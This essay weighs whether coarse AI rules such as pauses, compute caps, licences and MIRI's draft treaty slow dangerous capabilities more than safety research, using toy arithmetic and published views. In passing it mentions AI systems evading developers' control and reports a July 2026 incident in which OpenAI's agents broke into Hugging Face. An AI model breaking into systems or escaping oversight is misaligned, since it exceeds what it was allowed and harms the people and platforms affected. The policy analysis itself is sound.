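# Do Coarse AI Rules Slow Dangerous Capabilities More Than Safety Research?

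## What the question asks and how an answer would be measured

Governments can regulate AI development with rules that cover a whole class of work. One such rule would require a licence for every large training run, in which a developer feeds data through an AI model for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Suppose one team applies to build a stronger model than any that exists, and another applies to retrain a large existing model to find out whether it will behave dangerously. Both wait the same number of months for a licence. The rule has delayed both work that may create a danger and work that may reveal one, and its wording is not enough to determine which was set back more.

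A coarse rule applies to a whole class of AI work, whether a given project is dangerous or protective. A selective rule burdens work that regulators judge dangerous and spares or supports work that they judge protective. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, and includes training larger models and finding better training methods. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and testing for dangerous abilities.

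Rules range from coarse to selective, and most proposals fall somewhere in between. A general pause is at the coarse end. It is the bluntest form of pacing, which means deliberately controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed. A licence is a little less coarse if it comes with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rule applies. (Compute is the computing power used to train, study or run AI models.) Such a threshold can single out frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, but it sorts projects by size, not purpose, so the testing team still has to apply. A carve-out, an exemption for a named kind of work such as safety research, would let that team through, provided somebody can tell safety research from research that advances dangerous capabilities. This is hard when one project does both. A more selective rule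 might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The burden then grows with the danger of the project. A ban on only one named dangerous experiment would be about as selective as possible.

### Differential technological development

Concern about the order in which technologies arrive predates current AI rules. In *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats to human survival, Bostrom (2002) doubted that bans could stop a commercially attractive technology from arriving, at least where it needs no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. He argued that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps their order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, the strategy of delaying harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. In biotechnology,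 that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, except those made by countries one trusts.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the principle to AI far more capable than people. According to a university handout on the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the principle gives priority to delaying technologies that raise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and to speeding up those that lower it. Oddly in hindsight, Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting early, because it would help against other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

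Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would classify work on superintelligence as protective, and he takes this change as a sign that technologies are hard to classify more generally. For example, many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles, though it looked purely defensive, would have made the United States freer to strike first. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often say the answer in such cases is obvious but disagree about what it is. He does not reject differential technological development, but wants independent people to re-examine each classification regularly. He also thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, because a ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it does not stop the most determined people.

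*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) gave the fullest general statement of the idea, two decades after the first. Its model was climate policy, where advancing low-emission technology reduces the harm done by older technology. It proposed looking across a portfolio of technologies for chances to change their relative timing. A funder or regulator might delay a technology that increases risk, or bring forward one that defends against the risky technology, makes it safer or replaces it. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the approach but kept its two practical requirements: someone must be able to anticipate what a technology will do, and someone must be able to change when it arrives. It found both possible in some cases.

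A coarse rule is meant to change the timing of AI development without anyone having to predict which work will be dangerous. It may still happen to slow dangerous capabilities and safety research by different amounts, because they can depend to different degrees on whatever the rule restricts.

Spending heavily on protection while leaving capability research alone might avoid the problem, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about this approach under light-touch regulation. Defensive technology would have to be good enough in every domain that matters, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. If that is right, some delay is also needed, and we need to know what else a delaying rule slows.

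### Three measures

People who disagree about whether a rule "slows safety" are often measuring different things.

One measure is how much capability research and how much safety research gets done in a year. Another is the fraction of all AI research that goes to safety. The third is how much safety knowledge exists when a dangerous capability arrives, for instance when a model can first help a novice make a biological weapon or can first evade its developers' control.

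The last of these matters most because of the kind of risk involved. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction, from *Superintelligence*, between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world remains exposed to it, as the chance of an asteroid strike does. A step risk is concentrated during or just after a single event. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, and the danger of a step risk depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step. Safety knowledge that arrives two years later may be no use. If the harm built up gradually, late knowledge would still prevent much of it, and the yearly pace of safety research would be a better guide than it is here.

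The absolute pace of research is a misleading measure of a rule's effect. A rule can reduce the amount of safety research done each year and still leave more of it finished before the danger arrives, if the danger arrives much later. A rule can also slow capability research a great deal and still leave the world worse prepared. Safety's share of total research is a better indicator, though it doesn't show how long the better mix has been in place.

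### The arithmetic

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 units of capability research and developers complete 10 units a year, so it arrives in ten years. Safety research advances at 4 units a year, so 40 units are done when it arrives. If a rule halves the pace of capability research, the capability arrives in twenty years instead. Whether more than 40 units of safety research are done by then depends on how the same rule affects the pace of safety research.

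| Effect of the rule | Years to arrival | Safety units per year | Safety's share of yearly work | Safety units on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 4 | 29% | 40 |
| Capability cut by half, safety by a quarter | 20 | 3 | 38% | 60 |
| Both cut by half | 20 | 2 | 29% | 40 |
| Capability cut by half, safety by 60 percent | 20 | 1.6 | 24% | 32 |

Every rule in the table slows both capabilities work and safety research, and doubles the time until dangerous capabilities arrive. One rule leaves the world 50% better prepared than it would have been without the rule, one makes no difference to preparedness, and one leaves the world less prepared.

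Let *K* be the capability research needed, *c* its yearly rate and *s* the yearly rate of safety research. Safety on arrival is then *s* × *K*/*c*. A rule that cuts capability research by a fraction *a* and safety research by a fraction *b* multiplies that figure by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). Safety on arrival therefore rises only if *b* is smaller than *a*, meaning that the rule cuts safety research by a smaller proportion than it cuts capability research. This holds whether the cut comes through paperwork, waiting time or a higher price for compute.

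The condition makes the effect of a real rule easier to measure because it doesn't require an agreed unit of safety knowledge, and none exists. Two percentages are enough to show the direction of the effect, but they are hard to estimate because each compares what happened under the rule with what would have happened without it.

McAleese's estimates give rough probabilities for the same cases. McAleese put the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50 percent, and guessed that each further year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point, but called both figures very uncertain. If researchers keep working at their usual rate, the risk would fall to 40 percent after ten years and 30 percent after twenty. If a rule doubles the wait from ten years to twenty but also halves the research done each year, each year lowers the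 risk by only half a point, and the risk is still 40 percent when superintelligence arrives. If the rule cuts safety research by 60 percent instead, the risk after twenty years is 42 percent.

The timing of a rule changes the size of its effect but not its direction. Suppose the rule in the table's second row takes effect only in year eight, when 80 units of capability research and 32 of safety research are already done. The remaining 20 units of capability research take four years instead of two, and safety research reaches 44 units by the time the capability arrives. That is a gain of 4 units, compared with 20 if the rule had applied from the start. Safety's share of yearly work rises to 38 percent in either case, so share alone is a poor measure.

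The extreme case is a complete pause on capability research. Capability does not advance, so any safety research that continues is a gain. If safety work continues at a quarter of its usual rate during a one-year pause, it still adds one unit. This holds only if developers do not make up the lost time afterwards. McAleese lists a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power available to developers, among the factors that could increase AI risk.

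### What the arithmetic leaves out

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which requires scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which happens as time passes at a fixed scale. For example, a side effect may appear only after enough years, however many people are looking for it. Slower scaling also gives laws, institutions and technical remedies more time to develop. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by having a dangerous technology become safe at a rate that depends on the date and on how far developers have scaled it. Because that rate does not depend on how the speed limit affects safety researchers, it covers the part of the benefit that a coarse rule is least likely to reduce.

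This kind of learning loosens the condition. If one unit of safety knowledge arrives each year regardless of the rule, safety on arrival is 50 without a rule. The rule that cuts capability research by half and safety research by 60 percent, which lowered safety on arrival in the table, now raises it to 52. The more of the safety problem that can be solved just by waiting, the larger the cut in safety research that a delay can offset.

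*A note about differential technological development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a toy model of alignment research in which a critical resource is serial time, meaning time for work that has to happen in sequence. In this model, if dangerous capabilities are only 26 years away, making them arrive two years sooner can do serious harm. If the model is right, years matter more than the number of researchers, and a rule that adds years but leaves fewer researchers looks better than it does in the table.

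Spillovers run in both directions. A capability spillover is a capability gain produced by safety research, and where these spillovers are large, a rule that slows safety research also slows capability somewhat. Capability gains can also help safety research. McAleese expects alignment work to become more relevant as the first superintelligence approaches, because researchers will be surer that they are studying the right kind of system, and adds that better models may follow instructions more reliably. The handout on *Superintelligence* sets out a social version of the argument, that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, so starting that effort early gives society longer to prepare. On either account, a year of safety research done close to the frontier is worth more than a year done far behind it, but the arithmetic gives all units the same value.

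Displacement occurs when regulated work moves to places, firms or methods that the rule does not reach. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that if countries adopt safety norms unevenly, development may move to those with weaker oversight. Work can also move beyond a rule's reach without leaving the country. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes how small models, decentralised training and open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) weaken rules that rely on counting compute. Frontier training uses enormous data centres, so it seems to fit the exception Bostrom made in 2002 for technologies that need large plants, but these developments would erode that exception.

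Displacement matters here because it may preserve more capability research than safety research, which would make an otherwise neutral rule harmful. Take the rule that halves both kinds of work, and suppose that two fifths of the blocked capability research continues abroad while the blocked safety research stops. Capability then advances at 7 units a year, arrival comes after a little over fourteen years, and safety on arrival drops from 40 units to about 29.

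The arithmetic also counts safety knowledge that nobody applies. Making a system safe usually means giving up some performance, money or time, a loss called the safety tax, and a developer under pressure from rivals may be unwilling to accept it. A delay that makes AI safer on arrival is also not necessarily worthwhile. McAleese points out that delaying a superintelligence that would have been safe leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens.

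### Three views

One view is that coarse rules slow dangerous work most, because they most affect the largest and most expensive projects. Another is that they slow safety research as much or more, because safety researchers need the same models and compute but have less money and staff to handle the burden. A third is that regulators should write selective rules that hold back dangerous work while sparing or supporting the work that protects against it, rather than leave the balance to chance.

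## The case that coarse rules slow dangerous work most

Supporters of coarse rules argue that the most dangerous AI work depends on chips, data centres and money that a government can find and count, whereas much safety research depends on time, which a delay provides. Even an imprecise rule would then slow dangerous work more than safety research, without anyone having to sort projects.

This case assumes that societies can hold back a valuable technology, which many people worried about AI used to doubt. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replied that they do it all the time, with technologies such as nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. She also suspects that commercial pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until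 1939. She also objects to treating a temporary delay as worthless.

Grace's examples are good evidence that caution can slow a technology, but weaker evidence about what it slows most, so a case for coarse rules needs reasons specific to AI. In one example, American regulators held back protection against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year, by banning human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace also counts shifting effort from riskier to safer projects as a way of slowing AI, so her case does not rest on coarse rules alone.

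### Frontier training is hard to hide

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, gives one such reason in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). Frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute, which comes from a very narrow supply chain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe that chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing those processors. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, but expect the search to become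 quite difficult below about 100.

Much safety research doesn't require training a model near the frontier. Researchers can test how an existing model behaves, examine its internal workings or develop theory. Suppose a cap on large training runs blocks 70 percent of capability research and 30 percent of safety research. The amount of safety research completed by the time dangerous capabilities arrive would then be 0.7/0.3 times what it would have been without the cap, or more than double. These percentages are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones being similarly far apart.

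That is an empirical claim, and it would be undermined if safety researchers needed large training runs about as often as capability researchers do, or if developers could reach dangerous capabilities with modest amounts of compute. Carlsmith takes the second possibility seriously because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. He cites an estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people would be working on them, with less compute for experiments. He concludes that a large coalition could rely on compute limits for at least a few years, but doubts that they would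 work for decades.

### What a delay buys

Carlsmith argues that safety progress takes time, and that people fail if they lack the time to make each generation of AI safe before building the next. This holds even if AI systems do most of the safety research, because the amount of time they have still matters. Scher and colleagues add that governments would need years to prepare for mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power even if alignment were easy. Here the benefit comes from the delay itself, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's learning by waiting.

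Carlsmith puts the average person's chance of dying in a given year at about 0.75 percent, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. If a safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a further year of delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and the higher figure to someone who counts only people now alive.

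McAleese's guess of one percentage point per year reaches the top of that range, and even half of it is well above the lower end. Carlsmith thinks most of the gain would come in the first few years, while easy discoveries remain. He also reports a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom, considering only the interests of people now alive, finds that a slowdown of more than a few years is generally not worth it.

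How fast the risk falls is an empirical question, unlike whose interests to count, which is a moral one. Nobody can measure the rate directly, but a useful indirect test is whether safety methods developed on older models still work on newer ones. If they usually fail, extra years below the frontier do little to reduce the risk. One objection Grace has heard is that developers should therefore get as close to the dangerous system as they can, then stop and do their safety work.

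### Careful firms that act alone

A company can slow down without any rule. If it is ahead of its rivals, it can use its lead to do safety research, but only until they catch up. It can also drop out of the race, but less careful companies will carry on. Either way, the most careful developers bear the extra burden of safety and lose influence over what happens next.

Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with two rival countries. In the example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Getting there first lowers the risk by ten points if your rival is certain to rush, but rushing raises it by forty points if your rival is holding back. The best choice therefore depends on what each side expects of the other, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where rushing would be the better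 choice whatever the other side did. A rule that binds both sides can change those expectations. Persuasion would not be enough, because a developer who does not believe in the danger would rush regardless.

Carlsmith thinks national regulation is more likely to do this for companies within one country than a treaty is to do it between countries, though he is still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. Governments already stop airlines and drug makers from gaining an advantage by skipping safety checks. But whether a common rule slows dangerous work more than safety research depends largely on what companies do with the time. If every firm has to wait, a firm that spends the wait on safety loses less ground to its rivals, but a general pause doesn't require any firm to do so. This part of the case would fail if companies under a common rule devoted no larger share of their effort to safety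 than before.

Weaker rules would do less to relieve the pressure. Limits on chip exports can slow foreign developers, but American companies mostly compete with one another. Mandatory safety tests and protection for whistleblowers work mainly by revealing alarming behaviour, which may build support for stronger rules. Weaker rules also have drawbacks. Campaigners who work on a weak rule have less time for a strong one, and politicians who pass a weak rule may feel they have done enough. A rule may keep companies from voluntarily taking better precautions, and any slowdown delays useful products along with dangerous ones. It is unclear whether weak rules tend to lead to strong ones or take their place.

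### A number is harder to bend than a judgement

Coarse rules also have a political attraction. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that a government could not use a limit on compute to punish a company it disliked, because the limit would apply equally to every frontier company. A company might still bribe officials to ignore a breach, but investigators could compare the compute it used with the compute it was allowed. It is much harder to prove that an assessor was biased in judging a company's models to be safe.

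Scher and colleagues propose the same kind of rule for a different reason. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

The claim of equal treatment is too strong. A company with few customers, for example, would find it much harder to comply with a rule that most compute must serve customers. Officials also have to choose the threshold, and they can choose it with particular companies in mind. It is more defensible to claim that officials abuse numerical limits less often than they abuse judgements about risk. That claim would be false if regulators granted exemptions from numerical limits as unevenly as they granted discretionary approvals.

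### A pause, then minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States begins with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use their compute only to run finished models for outside customers, and to leave the rest idle. The project thinks the government could impose something like this today with almost no preparation.

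Taken literally, this would also stop safety experiments on the companies' own computers. The project would like to exempt them, but warns that auditors would struggle to tell them from capability research. Some safety research would presumably continue anyway, since outside researchers can use the models as customers and theorists need little compute. If capability research stops completely, even a little safety research is a gain, provided that developers do not make up the lost time later. They might make up some of it, since the project points out that companies could generate training data before the pause for use after it, and that their engineers would go on making inference cheaper.

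The pause is a stopgap, after which the project would let training resume under minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave 5 percent for capability research, so safety would receive five sixths of all research compute. The project assumes that spillovers from the safety share would advance capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute used directly for capability research. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the figures. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, since otherwise they could use the customer share to help build the next model.

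Only the customer share is a coarse rule. The safety share favours protective work. The project would police it mainly by requiring companies to publish their code and results, so auditors would not have to classify every experiment. It would start the safety share at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the arrangement was producing more safety than capability.

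The project has doubts about its own plan because fixed shares would add most of their extra time while AI systems were still relatively weak. It thinks extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with safety research. One alternative is to let companies use only models at least nine months old in their AI research, which would slow progress more at high capability levels. The project would ideally cap each company's assessed risk, but a cap would be harder to run and easier for a hostile government to abuse.

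Its members also disagree about when to begin pacing aggressively. They are confident about doing so once AI can fully automate software engineering, and their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Some think aggressive pacing would clearly be good now, while others expect it to make little difference or help only slightly. All of them would try a moderate version immediately.

China limits how long the United States could keep this up alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates the current American lead at four to eight months but expects catching up to take about a year, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and algorithms and would have fewer new ones to learn from during a pause.

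### A treaty that caps training compute

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. In response, they drafted a treaty, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses article by article. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed the treaty's central idea, a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The MIRI draft sets specific limits, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs.

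| Training run | Treatment in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by both American and Chinese inspectors, and approved training methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lowest threshold in roughly a week and the highest in two years. Owners would have to keep any larger cluster in a monitored facility. The ban would start below the amount of computation used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit.

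A cap on compute alone would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the cap last.

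The burden on safety research would depend on the size of the experiment. Small experiments would need no permission under the training rules. Medium-sized ones would need approval and could use only listed methods, which is awkward for researchers testing new ways to train models to be safe. For larger ones, the treaty's technical body could grant exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, even above the 10²⁴ limit, but either the United States or China could veto them. How much the treaty slowed dangerous work relative to safety research would therefore depend partly on officials' discretion, which supporters of simple limits had hoped to avoid.

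A long international halt also has dangers. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could pile up and drive very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. Carlsmith worries that enforcement could concentrate power, and that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He prefers rules that allow development in stages, with evidence of safety before each stage, to a single long halt.

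Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, disagree with Carlsmith most sharply about who should do the safety research that a delay makes possible. They are prepared for a halt to last decades, and one condition they suggest for ending it is that the alignment field has a record of solving problems over several years. They doubt that AI systems could safely do the work faster, because early systems might not be able to solve the hard problems and might not be trustworthy enough to try. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow, and he wants any restraint to let AI systems do alignment research, with enough compute and sufficiently capable models. If he is right, a cap low enough to rule out such models would also prevent much of the safety research that the delay was meant to allow.

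## The case that coarse rules slow safety work as much or more

Critics of coarse rules think that safety research needs the newest models as much as capability research does, and that safety researchers have less money, fewer staff and more scruples about getting round a rule than capability researchers do. Many of these critics take the dangers of AI seriously. Nora Belrose, for example, made this case in an essay for a 2023 debate on pausing AI, and Scott Alexander's survey of that debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous.

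### Learning from real models

Belrose argued that people rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they make AI safer by watching a model misbehave, changing something and watching again. A pause would have limited that work to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which she thought developers could already align quite well. She also pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and worked on theory, philosophy and toy experiments. In her view, this work produced little of use and left misleading ideas behind.

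Other participants disputed Belrose's history. Alexander, summing up a long argument over Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, says the theory was useful but most of the speculation about practical research now seems outdated. Even if Belrose is right about those years, a pause would not recreate them, because researchers would keep the models they already have. Her argument also dates from the GPT-4 era. A pause that began today would leave researchers with far stronger models and more serious misbehaviour to study, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

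In the comments on *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* (2026), one reader says the value of a pause depends on whether alignment methods that work on one model also work on the next. If they do, a pause gives researchers more time to find good methods by experimenting under a fixed limit on capability. If they don't, the reader thinks humanity is in deep trouble with or without a pause. The reader doesn't know whether several years of experiments on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would have led to methods that prevented the Hugging Face incident. Another commenter thinks a pause would leave people with weaker tools against a threat that kept growing.

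In a middle case, methods might work on the next generation of models but fail three generations later. Researchers would then run out of useful experiments during a long halt at one level, but not during a series of shorter halts. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, describes a similar ideal, a global pause that ends once developers can go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe and resumes before they go beyond that point. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers can learn the most from experiments, and last almost as long as the lead over rivals. Its weakness is that nobody may recognise when to start. Belrose's argument is therefore strongest against a long pause that starts early and stays at one level.

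### The jump after a pause

Belrose also worried about what happens when a pause ends. Most of the proposals she had in mind would stop companies from training stronger models but let chips keep improving. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. Safety researchers would miss the chance to study the slightly stronger models in between, where they might have found faults that were still harmless.

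A jump could cancel the benefit of a pause. In the running example, capability research advances 10 units a year and safety research 4, with the danger at 100. Suppose a five-year pause on capability research begins after year five, and safety research continues at half speed.

| Pace of capability research after the pause | Safety units on arrival |
|---|---|
| No pause at all | 40 |
| Same as before | 50 |
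| Twice as fast | 40 |
| Three times as fast | 37 |

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) found no good example of such a jump in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years but never quite returned to its old trend and soon stalled again. Optical cables returned to trend after a pause, but a technical problem caused that pause, so this case provides little evidence about bans.

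Catch-up after a ban may be rare because governments seldom lift one completely. In 1974, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and a year later strict guidelines replaced the halt. Investors and students also move to other fields while a ban lasts. A ban on AI progress would also reduce demand for AI chips, which would probably slow their improvement.

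This is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because the useful comparisons are the far fewer technologies that an outside event halted while their main input kept improving. A reader of the AI Impacts post also objects that research on the technology itself usually limits progress, whereas for AI the limit may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper. Still, the search is a good reason not to treat a jump as the normal result of a pause.

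The size of the possible jump also depends on what the rule covers. MIRI's draft treaty restricts better chips as well as training, so it would leave less unused hardware. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 while adding hardware. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the two countries first pause training, then resume it under rules that open all frontier research to inspection, and build many more data centres along the way. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. If the agreement failed, AI systems could improve one another much faster than if there had been no agreement.

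The project's answer is to make sure the new data centres do not outlive the agreement. China would build its new ones in Canada and America in Mongolia, within easy reach of the other side. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building them is a good idea only if that threat is reliable, governments can verify the data, and scaling up quickly brings large benefits.

### Careful companies obey first

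A weakly enforced rule most affects the people who would have been careful anyway. Alexander makes this point about companies, and Karnofsky calls the result an "honor system". He fears that people who worry about the risks would leave AI development while those who worry less raced ahead, leaving protective work further behind capability.

Suppose two companies each do half of the capability research in the running example, but one does three quarters of the safety research. If only that company obeys a rule that halves all its research, safety on arrival falls from 40 units to about 33. If it slows only its capability research, safety on arrival rises to about 53 instead. The harm therefore depends on whether a careful company can keep up its safety work while slowing its capability research.

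Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of stronger models, once committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes this as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Karnofsky supported the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

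Anthropic has a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. The conclusion also applies only to a company that pauses alone. A rule that inspectors enforce on every frontier company would remove the problem within one country, which is a large part of the case for having a rule. A careful company doesn't always end up isolated, either. Anthropic says in its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union then began to require something similar. But those laws require companies to write and publish a framework, which is a much lighter burden than requiring them to stop.

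### Fixed costs fall hardest on small groups

Applying for a licence takes lawyers, paperwork and time, and much of the expense is the same whatever the size of the project. If an application costs $500,000, that is 0.05 percent of the budget of a billion-dollar training project, but a quarter of the budget of a university group with $2 million. Delay also hurts small groups more. A large company can move its staff to another project while it waits for approval, but a six-month wait uses up a sixth of a three-year research grant.

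In an invented example, half of all safety research takes place in small groups that lose a quarter of their output, while large companies lose 5 percent of their safety and capability research. Safety research then falls by 15 percent and capability research by 5 percent, so safety on arrival drops by about a tenth. There is little direct evidence on how heavily AI rules burden universities and small safety groups.

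Belrose expected that officials would have to check whether each safety project might also advance capabilities, and she thought this would slow safety research as much as the American drug regulator, the FDA, slows medicine. Alexander agrees that regulators tend to block good things along with bad ones. He cites drug approval, which is so expensive that few new medicines get through, but adds that someone who fears AI could destroy the world might accept a similar result for AI. This is a fair defence of slow regulation in general, but it doesn't show that regulation would slow dangerous capabilities more than safety research, because an agency that is overcautious about everything delays safety projects too.

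A better answer is to exempt small projects. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, places no requirements on anyone training a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Such a threshold protects most university experiments but leaves the problem for safety groups that need a licence and are too small to employ a compliance department.

### Rules on products can speed up research

Some rules restrict what companies may sell rather than what they may train. For example, a law might keep AI out of certain jobs to protect the people who do them. A company that sells less has spare chips, which it can use for research.

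Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its compute to serve customers and 40 percent for research, and a product rule reduces the customers' share to 40 percent, so research compute grows by half. If capability and safety research both speed up by half, the danger in the running example arrives in less than seven years instead of ten, with the same 40 units of safety research done. The world then has over three fewer years to prepare and loses any safety knowledge that comes only with time, even though the balance between capability and safety research hasn't changed. Outside safety researchers who use the companies' models as customers may also lose access.

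The effect may not last, because companies need revenue, or the promise of it, to buy their next chips. AI Impacts argues that regulation can quickly drive investment out of a young industry. A product rule could therefore speed up research at first and slow it later. If dangerous capabilities are two years away, the extra compute may arrive in time to matter, while the loss of investment may come too late. If they are fifteen years away, the loss of investment probably matters more. The AI Futures Project's plan for minimum shares of compute avoids the problem by requiring companies to keep most of their compute for customers.

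### Would the work move abroad?

Belrose predicted that a pause in some countries would send research to others. Governments outside the pause would invite investment, and the researchers who cared least about safety would be the first to leave. Others might stay at home and train models on computers overseas. *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, 2026) adds that a single country that refused to join could become a haven for compute and a centre of AI development.

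The argument depends on her guess about who would leave. In the earlier displacement example, safety on arrival fell from 40 units to 29 because two fifths of the blocked capability research continued abroad and none of the blocked safety research did. If two fifths of the safety research had moved too, the figure would have stayed at 40. Belrose may well be right that people who worry about AI have less reason to flee a rule meant to slow it, but nobody has tested this.

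Researchers are also the easiest part of a frontier AI centre to move. A new centre would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, electricity and buildings for them, and investors willing to pay. Governments that control the chip supply chain can refuse to export the chips, although Alexander expects this to slow China only a little, until its own chips are good enough. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and concludes that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones. This supports a treaty that includes every major AI power, but it does not help against a country that stays out and develops AI openly.

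China, in particular, would not need anything to move there. Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project expect a Chinese company to catch up within six months to a year. If that happened, a pause by the United States alone would delay the world's most advanced AI by a year at most, plus any time the new leaders lost because they had no newer American work to copy. After that, the rule would not cover the developers at the frontier.

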